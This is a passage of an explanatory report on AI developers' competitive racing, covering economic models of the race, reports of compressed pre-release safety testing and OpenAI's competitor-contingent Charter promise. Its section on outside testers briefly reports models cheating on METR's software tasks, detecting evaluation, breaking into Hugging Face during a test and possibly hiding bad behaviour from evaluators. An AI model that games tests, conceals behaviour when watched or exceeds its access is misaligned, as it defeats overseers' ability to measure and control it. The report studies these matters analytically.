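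The firms race because a firm that drops out is still exposed to the danger. With four firms in the example, winning is worth −27 on average, but letting an equally careless rival win is worth −64. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but it can't ensure that alone. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms hit by a catastrophe either way "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

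This could explain why some executives warn that AI is extremely dangerous while spending billions to build it. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm would ease the pressure on each to keep up. But their behaviour would also make sense if they thought the danger was serious and the expected value still positive, so it doesn't show that the industry has passed the critical size.

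*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model in which firms choose when to invest. It describes a "suicide region", where competition makes firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose from it. Even the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone doesn't restrain them, because each firm wants to control a decisive advantage. The paper argues that well-designed private liability could still deter unsafe deployment. No firm would be left to pay damages after such a catastrophe, but the same failures of control can also cause smaller disasters that a firm would survive and have to pay for, and it can't be sure before deployment which kind would happen.

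The critical size also determines whether giving firms more resources makes AGI safer. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it less dangerous in an industry below the critical size, because firms use some of the extra resources for safety, but more dangerous in an industry above it. A government that limited computing power could therefore reduce safety if only a few firms were racing. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities. This would be hard to do, because a regulator would need to know whether the industry was above or below the critical size, which depends on the firms' private estimates of profit and disaster.

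Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that two other measures can help in some conditions:

- **Commitment devices.** If a firm can convincingly bind itself to spend more on safety and move more slowly, its rivals also slow down, and all of them may be better off.
- **A cautious public entrant.** A government project that puts safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful.

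A public project would add another competitor and divide resources further, so it could help only if its caution outweighed that effect. A government that feared losing to another country might not stay cautious.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-seeking firms that can respond to each other would restrain themselves without government involvement. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, also between 0 and 1, as safety research or society's preparations progress.

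The danger depends on D, the distance by which the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard λ, or rate at which disaster strikes, is

λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0, and λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0.

The term λ₀ allows the danger to jump as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. The function φ starts at zero and never falls as D grows, although it may level off. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because models that are already too capable remain dangerous until safety catches up.

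In one model, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βB), where α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, which are all they care about.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, tied firms race up to the threshold and then rise with it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it reaches them. A firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader decides how far to go before waiting for it.

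Which pattern can last depends on the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make endless racing from the threshold worth as much to the firms as the actual, changing hazard does. The second column below gives the general result, and the third applies it to one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, in which α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Which patterns are equilibria | Effective hazard | In the example |
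|---|---|---|
| Only racing | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 |
| Both racing and pacing | Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 |
| Only pacing | Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 |

The lower limit is the extra growth in profit that the firms get when both race. Racing adds 1 − g more capability per unit of time than pacing. Each firm gains α from its own extra capability and loses β from its rival's. If the hazard is smaller than the extra growth in profit, both firms prefer to race, and no threat or promise will keep them at the threshold.

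The upper limit applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. If the firm slows down, it gives up the full α on the capability it doesn't build, while the rival keeps advancing. A leader can gain some safety by slowing down, but only until the rival catches up. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is high.

Between the limits, the same two firms facing the same danger may either race or pace. At an effective hazard of 0.9 in the example, each firm's future is worth 0.40 if both pace from a level start and about 0.345 if both race. A firm slightly ahead that slows down until a determined rival catches up, and then races again, gets only 0.340. Both firms would prefer to pace, but each does best by racing if it expects the other to race. Trusting each other to pace would be enough for both to stop racing.

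Firms can sustain pacing more easily if safety research advances faster, if the danger is greater or if they are more patient. A company that must show growth before its next funding round is less patient, so financial pressure could make a race more likely even if the technology stayed the same. Firms also have to start pacing early. Once they are far enough above the threshold, they race even in the pacing pattern, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and expose them to danger in the meantime.

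Great danger restrains the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not those above the critical market size in the other model, because a careful firm can achieve more in the first. When the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model pauses, the frontier stays where it is until the only other firm catches up, and both firms have steady profits to protect. In the other model, a firm that slows down in a crowded industry leaves the race to its rivals and still suffers if they cause a disaster. A world with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese developers close behind looks more like the crowded case, although few firms may actually be able to take the lead at any moment.

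The most doubtful assumption in Fudenberg and Koh's model is that safety improves at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. Real developers pay for much of the research that would raise the threshold. They could speed it up by moving staff and computing power from other work, or neglect it during a race. They also disagree about where the threshold is, so one firm may keep going after a rival thinks both should stop.

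### When firms cannot see each other's unreleased models

Pacing lasts only if a firm that speeds up expects its rival to notice. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a delay, L, between building a capability and deploying it, during which rivals cannot see the capability. A firm that secretly races while the other paces gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap, because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

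Pacing is impossible with any delay if the effective hazard is below the lower limit, and can survive any delay if it is above the upper limit. Between the limits, pacing works up to a maximum delay, provided the hazard always stays below the upper limit. With the numbers used above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.09 units of time for a constant hazard of 0.6, and about 0.61 for a constant hazard of 0.9. Greater danger gives firms more reason to keep to the threshold, so they can tolerate knowing less about each other.

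Information had the opposite effect in the 2013 model, because each team chose its level of safety only once. A leader that saw that a rival was close cut its own precautions, and the other teams could not respond. In the 2026 model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same. Because both firms know this in advance, neither gains as much by trying to pull ahead.

A report about a rival's unreleased model would help companies that are already pacing to check on each other. But in a final sprint, where nobody expects another chance to respond, the leader might only learn from it that its lead was small. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators, such as the organisation METR, work inside companies and track their internal progress. This would help most if rivals learned of a breakthrough soon enough to react.

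In this version of the model, unreleased capabilities cause no danger and earn no profit. Neither is true of actual developers, whose unreleased systems can do harm and help to build their successors. A secret lead might then grow, which would make keeping progress secret more tempting than the model implies.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Gan modeled the race numerically, with three firms in a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses what share to use for making models more capable, and serves customers with the rest. If any firm causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything they have at stake.

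The inputs are assumptions about a scenario, not estimates of what will happen. The 18-month full-speed takeoff and its 75% probability of catastrophe come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing firms would use half their computing power for capability research.

Three considerations affect a firm's choice of speed:

- **Discounting.** A firm prefers profits sooner. Gan sets the cost of waiting at 0.25% a month, or 3% a year.
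- **The hazard externality.** With three firms, each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.
- **The contest.** Arriving earlier improves a firm's chance of becoming the commercial leader, a prize that makes up half of what the industry has at stake.

In the contest, each month of lead multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by e^κ. With Gan's value of κ = 0.075, a firm that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level.

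Gan measures the benefit of delay as a reduction in cumulative hazard, H, the total danger over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a probability of 75% means H is about 1.39. At racing speed, if all three firms took one month longer, H would fall by about 0.083 and the probability would drop from 75% to roughly 73%. Because no firm's chance of winning would change, each would give up only 0.25% of its payoff, and all three would be better off on balance.

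A firm that delays by a month on its own reduces H by only a third as much, or about 0.028. It loses the same 0.25% by waiting and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. This total loss of 2.75% is about equal to the benefit, so the firm keeps its current timing.

Multiplying this cost by three gives what Gan calls the racing hurdle, the reduction in hazard at which a firm would accept another month of delay:

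Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%.

Here N is the number of firms, r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, the firms would accept the month for a reduction of only 0.25%. The contest accounts for 7.5 points of the difference and the hazard externality for 0.5.

Gan then solved the model with each force removed:

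| Arrangement | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but arriving early wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
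| A common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A common rule could reduce the risk even further, to 4.1%, if every firm also spent a quarter of its computing power on safety.

The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the level under the common rule. If firms first begin to count all the danger they create, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the last 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A firm that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every private benefit of speed, including the prize.

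These shares also depend on how dangerous a full-speed takeoff would be. When Gan assumed a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest's share was 69% if the contest was removed first and 20% if it was removed second. The average was 44%, so the hazard externality mattered slightly more than the contest in that case.

The finding that the contest matters so much is partly circular. Gan chose κ so that racing firms would spend exactly half of their computing power on capability research, so the contest had to explain whatever speed the other forces could not. If a full-speed takeoff carries less than about a 12% probability of catastrophe, the other forces alone make firms spend at least half, and no value of κ fits. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates are only 5% to 10%, but replies that these should be lower than the model's because they don't assume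 a full-speed takeoff. That is reasonable, but it means the central case depends on one group's judgment.

The common rule in the model maximises the firms' own payoffs. It leaves out what customers would lose by waiting for better AI and what a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so the 69 months are also not a recommendation for society.

### One firm's restraint, shared findings and audits

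If one firm in Gan's model slows to the speed set by the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three firms. If the firm makes a milder cut, to a 10% share, the risk falls only to 68%.

In one model, rivals can speed up when one firm slows down. Whether they do depends on how large the prize is compared with what a firm keeps if it loses. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments to slow down, because rivals in their model respond by slowing down too. But in both models, the careful firm has to make a promise it would later be tempted to break.

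Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge by all the firms would not hold, because each could improve its chance of winning by breaking it. This conclusion depends on assuming that every firm picks one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff period. Under that assumption, firms can't respond to cheating, so the threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't exist. Firms that could detect cheating within weeks might keep a pledge that fails in Gan's model.

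If firms published every finding about capabilities as soon as they made it, the race would slow as much as it would under a common rule. No firm could get ahead, because its discoveries would help its rivals just as much. Each firm's research would also advance the whole industry, so the firm would take account of all the danger its research added.

This result is about ideal openness and gives little support to the open-weight releases that companies make today. A company that releases a model's weights months after building it has already had its head start, and it may keep its training methods secret. Gan notes that private research and foreign rivals who read the findings could restart the race. Gan's model also defines catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, which leaves out the harm that criminals or terrorists could do with published capabilities.

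Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which six AI and chip companies accept safety controls and audits. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because it leaves each firm free to choose its speed and doesn't change the reward for arriving first. Audits could still lower the risk by making firms take safety more seriously. If every firm raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. But the firms would put the rest into capability research, leaving none for customers.

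Making safety research more productive has a similar drawback. Suppose each month of research taught firms 25% more. If firms kept to their old speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would feel safe enough to race faster, so it would fall only to 66%. In Gan's examples, this extra speed cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit of better safety research. Audits and safety research are still useful, but neither is a substitute for a limit on speed. An auditor with the power to stop a launch, however, might force firms to slow down in order to pass.

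### What would decide between the models

In all three models, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do, and firms can go faster than is good for them as a group, even if they understand the danger and would suffer from it themselves. The models differ on how much one firm can achieve alone and whether greater danger makes firms hold back. Better data could settle some of these differences.

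It would help to know how much a short lead is worth and how long the benefit lasts. In Gan's model, halving κ lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 29 and cuts the risk to 49%, while doubling κ shortens the takeoff to less than 15 months. Developers' sales records could show how many customers leave when a rival launches a better model, and how many return after the next release. If most return within weeks, a short delay does a developer little harm. The records would still be an imperfect guide to a takeoff, where a lead might be much harder to reverse.

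The case for slowing down also depends on how much danger a month of extra safety work removes. In Gan's model, extra time is valuable only because researchers use it to learn how to make AI safer. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow the firms. Developers could estimate the danger removed by running the same safety tests on a model before and after several more months of work, although the tests would miss any danger nobody had thought to test for.

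The delay before rivals learn of an internal model is easier to measure. An evaluator with access to a company's records could compare the date when staff began using a model with the date of its release. Records of chip purchases and hiring could also show whether new competitors add to the industry's resources or mostly take them from existing firms. Gan's assumption and that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues differ mainly on this point.

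A rival's release can lead a company to hurry or to wait. According to Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, firms deploy too early if being first brings a large advantage, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also hold back to learn from what happens to a rival's product, and too few firms may then enter the market. Researchers could look for both patterns by studying how companies respond to each other's launches. If companies are racing, they should bring launches forward or shorten their tests when a rival is about to release a model. If they are waiting to learn from one another, they should launch later, after the first company's mistakes have become public.

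## Release dates and testing time under competition

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employees and journalists have described several cases where a developer rushed a launch or shortened its tests while a rival was ahead or close behind. Many of these accounts come from unnamed staff, and the companies dispute parts of them. Developers don't routinely publish their planned and actual testing times, so outsiders have to infer the effect of competition from incomplete evidence.

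### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

In December 2022, Google declared a "code red" because it saw ChatGPT as a threat to its search engine. Grant and Metz of The New York Times reported that Google had moved staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help build and release AI products before a conference the following May. The newspaper had obtained a memo and an audio recording. Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing and reducing potential harms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). At Meta, employees circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster.

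Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, and the speed of the move surprised Google, as Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, about six weeks later. Two employees who reviewed Google's AI products had tried to stop the launch in March because they believed the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Ethicists and other staff at Microsoft had also warned that a chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking.

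Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rejected the idea that AI development was just a competitive race, writing in May 2023 that building AI responsibly was "the only race that really matters" (quoted in Competition Policy International's *Google Says AI ‘Not A Race’ As Microsoft Launches Upgrades*).

Competition is still the best explanation for what Google did. Within weeks of a rival's launch, it assigned some of its safety staff product work and considered shortening reviews. Better testing methods or smaller updates would not explain this. But the proposal doesn't prove that reviews became shorter, and these accounts don't give the number of days Google saved.

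Microsoft's staff raised concerns about the company's chatbot plans roughly half a year before ChatGPT came out and about ten months before Bard's launch, so those plans can't have begun as a reaction to ChatGPT's success. But by February 2023 Microsoft had a strong reason to hurry, because it was a distant second in search and could win users from Google.

Rushing a release could also be expensive. When Google presented Bard, the chatbot gave an answer containing an error that a web search would have exposed. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value in a day, according to Tercek's *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics*. The loss would give Google a reason to check its products better if investors disliked the carelessness, but a reason to move even faster if they saw the error as a sign that Google was behind.

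### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model was its first big chance to apply its new preparedness framework, a set of tests for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. According to a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that safety team members felt pressured to speed through these tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

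A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the evaluations took place within a week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners. Held said it had delayed some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

OpenAI had also prepared for the short schedule. The team held practice runs in the weeks before the launch and arranged for human evaluators to be ready in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, company leaders had agreed to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the new one produced alarming results. This plan let OpenAI keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed. It didn't add time for analysis, and the team warned the internal advisory group that reviews the results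 to expect little of it.

Both sides therefore agree that OpenAI fitted the tests around a launch date, but disagree about whether this made the tests worse. It may not have been an isolated case. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI three months before the launch, had noticed a pattern of safety work being rushed to meet shipping dates.

The case is weaker evidence about competition. The Post reported accusations that leaders had put commercial interests before safety, but it didn't identify a rival whose product determined the date. A company with no competitors can also announce a launch too early and then refuse to postpone it.

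### From six months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models. The newspaper interviewed eight people familiar with the testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that testers had a few days for o3, a model that reasons step by step before answering, compared with six months for GPT-4. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI.

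Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient. It also defended testing "checkpoints", versions saved before a model is finished, saying they were nearly identical to the final product.

Automation could explain why the same tests took less time, but the sources also said that OpenAI hadn't run some tests on its newer models. To find out how far a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers can train it further on specialised material and then retest it. This requires custom datasets and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done such work only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini included a result only for GPT-4o. OpenAI might have omitted the work because of its cost, whether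 or not it faced competition.

At least one outside group had more time than "days" might suggest. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, spent 15 days on earlier checkpoints of o3 and the smaller o4-mini, according to OpenAI's system card (2025). Government institutes in the United States and Britain also had early access. Fifteen days is much less than the six months given for GPT-4, but that figure apparently covers all the testing rather than one group's access.

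Other evaluators' access has varied widely. METR received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release, and it reported having four weeks of access to GPT-5. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

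| Model | Year | What the figure measures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Testing as a whole | 6 months |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risks | 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | METR's access before release | 1 week |
| o3 | 2025 | METR's work on earlier checkpoints | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | METR's access before release | 4 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | Work by Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute | Less than 1 week |

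These figures measure different things, so they can't show an industry trend. The three METR figures are the most comparable, and they rose between February and August 2025, a period of intense competition. METR's access therefore didn't shrink steadily as OpenAI's lead narrowed. OpenAI may have allowed more time because GPT-5 was a more important release, or because Financial Times coverage had embarrassed it.

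Charnock and colleagues reviewed public evaluation reports and found that outside testers still tended to get days instead of weeks to test a model. With more time, evaluators could design tests for the particular model, fix faults in those tests and run them again. Longer testing would also take up the developer's staff time and could delay the release. A developer in a close race has more to lose from a delay, but even one with no rivals would save staff time by refusing the extension.

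### OpenAI's "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it topped several public rankings. On 1 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red". In a memo, he promised a new model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in internal evaluations, according to Goldman (2025). According to The Verge's sources, cited in TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*, OpenAI moved the planned release of this model, GPT-5.2, from later in December to the 9th.

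GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI had been building the model for many months and that selected customers had been trying it for several weeks, which would mean it existed before Altman's memo.

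These accounts are compatible, because a company can bring forward the launch of a nearly finished model. If The Verge's sources were right, OpenAI launched less than three weeks early because of Gemini 3. This case is better evidence about timing than most of the others, since it includes both a planned date and a reason for changing it.

There is much less evidence that OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 too little. Companies such as Shopify and Zoom had early access and could judge whether the model was useful, but they would not normally check whether it could help build a weapon. Simo said OpenAI only releases models once it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols, and that GPT-5.2 improved on "pretty much every dimension of safety". None of the reports describes a test that OpenAI dropped. OpenAI took the staff and computing power for the code red from other projects, including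 advertising, agents and the video generator Sora, whereas Google in 2022 had taken some from Trust and Safety.

OpenAI also had a financial reason to hurry. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Keegan in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, Altman seemed to fear that the company couldn't pay for the $1.4 trillion of deals it had signed if ChatGPT lost its appeal. This reason was tied to competition, because Gemini 3 threatened OpenAI's finances by giving customers a product they could switch to.

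### What outside testers said in 2026

In July 2026, some outside testers told reporters that their time with models before release had again become much shorter, in some cases falling from weeks to days, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Many also had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and it accepted only a limited number of requests. A group that gets half as many requests a day needs two weeks to do one week's testing, so counting only the lost days understates how much testing is lost.

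Axios wrote that American companies were racing to get new models to market, but the testers also described other problems. Larger tests are expensive because they use more computing power. Models increasingly cheat on tests or detect when they are being tested. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said access periods are short and requests are limited because companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side". A law that guaranteed access could help with this even if competition stayed as strong.

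The testers didn't say which companies had cut their time or give figures for particular models. By contrast, OpenAI called its testing of GPT-5.6 before general release its "most extensive evaluation period yet", combining human testers with large-scale automated tests. According to its announcement of the limited preview, OpenAI had already spent several weeks looking for weaknesses before it gave a few trusted partners access at the request of the US government. The general release came on 9 July, according to *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026). OpenAI was describing its own product, and "extensive" could refer to the number of tests instead of the number of days. But the government's request made most customers wait longer, at a time when OpenAI's rivals were also launching new models.

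METR (2026) estimated how long the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, can complete half the time would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating by the model as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on the same software. METR therefore didn't treat any of its figures as a robust measurement.

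OpenAI had given METR good access, including the model's private reasoning and a version without some of its usual restrictions. METR was more worried about future models that might learn to hide bad behaviour. It said that no traditional pre-release test could rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A week more or less of testing would make little difference to that danger. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued that a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test that July. The number of days before public release is therefore an incomplete measure of the danger.

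### The launches of 22 September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within hours of each other on 22 September, days after the heads of both companies called for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* described both companies as under commercial pressure because they needed a return on huge investments and faced cheap competitors, especially from China.

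The new models were a smaller advance than some coverage suggested. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 matched its flagship, Fable, on most tasks at a 20% lower price. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were cheaper, faster versions of GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier that month. Releasing a cheaper model doesn't necessarily break a promise to advance capabilities more slowly, but it brings in revenue that can pay for the next advance.

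Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic didn't skip safety work. The company said that Opus 5.5 had the same safeguards as Fable for cybersecurity, biology and AI development, and did better than any earlier model in tests of whether it behaved as intended. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Opus 5.5, carried out with Anthropic and dated the day of the launch. The date implies that METR had access beforehand, but doesn't show how much. Anthropic also acknowledged that the model often suspected it was being tested, which made its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

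Anthropic and OpenAI twice released models within two days of each other in September, according to dates in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on the 2nd, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd. Anthropic then released Sonnet 5.5 on the 28th, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on the 29th.

Some of this could be coincidence. If each company had picked three of September's 22 weekdays at random, there would have been about a 37% chance of at least one shared date, and about a 5% chance that all three pairs of launches would fall within two weekdays of each other. Pure luck is therefore unlikely, although the 5% figure overstates the evidence against it because the pattern was chosen after looking at the dates. A company may also hold a finished model and announce it when a rival does, to share the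 attention. That would be a response to competition, but it would move the launch by a few days and would not necessarily shorten testing.

### How often new models come out

Several researchers have compiled release dates, which are easier to find than test periods. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) has the largest list, with 338 model releases from January 2025 to October 2026, or about 15 a month. It dates each model by the month of its first public release, taken from the developer's own documents, such as model cards and release notes, and counts previews as releases. It includes general-purpose, reasoning and programming models but not image, video or speech generators. The list starts in 2025, so it can't be used to compare the present pace with that of 2022.

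*Think Fast* (2026) has a smaller list that goes back further. OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019, GPT-3 in May 2020, GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, at intervals of 15, 22 and 12 months. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between May 2025 and April 2026, at intervals of three, three, three and two months.

Releases have therefore become much more frequent, but the time between two releases does not show how long the second model was tested. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than a month after GPT-5.1, though it had been building GPT-5.2 for many months. A company can test one model while it sells another and trains a third. With enough staff and computing power to run two or three tests at once, it could release a model every month and still test each one for ten weeks.

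Frequent launches would be better evidence of competition if developers released models faster when rivals were close and more slowly when one developer was clearly ahead. Researchers could in principle test this with lists of release dates, but they would need a good measure of each developer's lead and would have to account for better chips and methods, which benefit all developers at about the same time.

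### Other reasons for shorter tests

A company can test a model in fewer days without testing it less thoroughly. If 10 people need 20 days to test a model, hiring 30 more could cut that to 5 days, provided the work can be divided evenly. Automated tests also save time because thousands of them can run at once.

Some testing is harder to speed up with automation. Somebody has to notice that a result is strange, work out why and design another test, which may produce another strange result. Even a large team has to do these steps in order. Automation is therefore a better explanation for faster routine checks than for giving outside experts only a few days with a new kind of model.

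Smaller updates may also need less testing. In November 2025, METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version of GPT-5.1 for programming, was an incremental improvement that posed little risk of the dangers METR was studying. The model succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Repeating six months of testing for such a small change would probably have wasted the testers' time.

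But small changes add up. Seven months later, METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about four times the figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although it was very uncertain. A company that tests each update only briefly because it differs little from the last one may never test thoroughly after a large overall change. METR tried to address this by forecasting how much OpenAI's models could improve over the next six months and judging whether a model at the top of that range would be dangerous. Such a forecast can cover several updates, but only while progress stays on trend.

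Competition may shorten testing indirectly, by leading developers to automate tests or release smaller updates. A developer might automate its tests to launch before a rival, or release small updates because customers would leave if it waited a year for a big one. Developers also bid against each other for chips, which raises the cost of the computing power used in testing. Attributing to competition only the reduction in testing time that these causes don't explain would therefore understate its influence. Still, not every shorter test is due to competition, because a monopolist would also want to save money on testing.

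The best evidence of a rival's influence would be a plan listing a model's tests and launch date, written before the rival's announcement, and a record of what happened afterwards. If the company then dropped tests from the plan, better tools or a smaller update would be unlikely to explain the change. The public evidence on GPT-5.2 comes close to this standard for the launch date but includes no list of tests. There is good evidence that GPT-4o's tests were compressed, but no clear link to a rival. Google's response to ChatGPT has the clearest link to a rival, but the evidence about testing concerns reassigned staff, overruled reviewers and a proposal, not a measured reduction.

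### Expert opinion

Many experts nevertheless worry that competition will lead to unsafe releases. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers.

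"Competitive dynamics" received an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, the same as dangerous capabilities and among the highest of all the risks. If organisations and governments took no new measures, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that it would cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical measures to reduce the risk, the estimate fell to between 5% and 10%.

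The percentages are averages of personal judgments, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as measured frequencies. The experts also had little chance to express doubt about whether competition affects safety, because the definition they received described developers or states racing to deploy AI and thereby "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". An expert who gave this a high rating was judging how much harm such a race could do, not whether OpenAI would have tested GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for longer if it had faced weaker rivals.

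## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

A developer can try to resist competitive pressure by making safety commitments in advance. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies' policies commonly include a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready. Halting puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage when a rival is close behind, and several developers' policies make allowance for this.

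A competitor-contingent commitment is a safety promise whose requirements depend on what rival developers do. It may require a company to do more if a rival is careful, or allow it to do less if a rival is careless. OpenAI has published commitments of both kinds.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

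OpenAI still competes with every other frontier developer, so it has evidently not decided that any of them meets this description. It is hard to see what would change its mind, because it would have to conclude that a rival had good values, took safety seriously, would probably succeed within two years and would do so before OpenAI. OpenAI makes all these judgments itself, and if it believes it is ahead, it does not have to consider the other three conditions.

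The two-year trigger works poorly when leads last only a few months. Suppose Anthropic had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI, slightly behind, had a 55% chance. Each would meet the suggested condition for the other to stop competing, so it would be unclear which one should. The promise would be easiest to apply if one careful project were years ahead, but there would then be little racing to prevent.

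Keeping the promise would also cost OpenAI much more now than in 2018, when it had no ChatGPT subscribers. It now needs revenue from subscribers to pay for its computing contracts.

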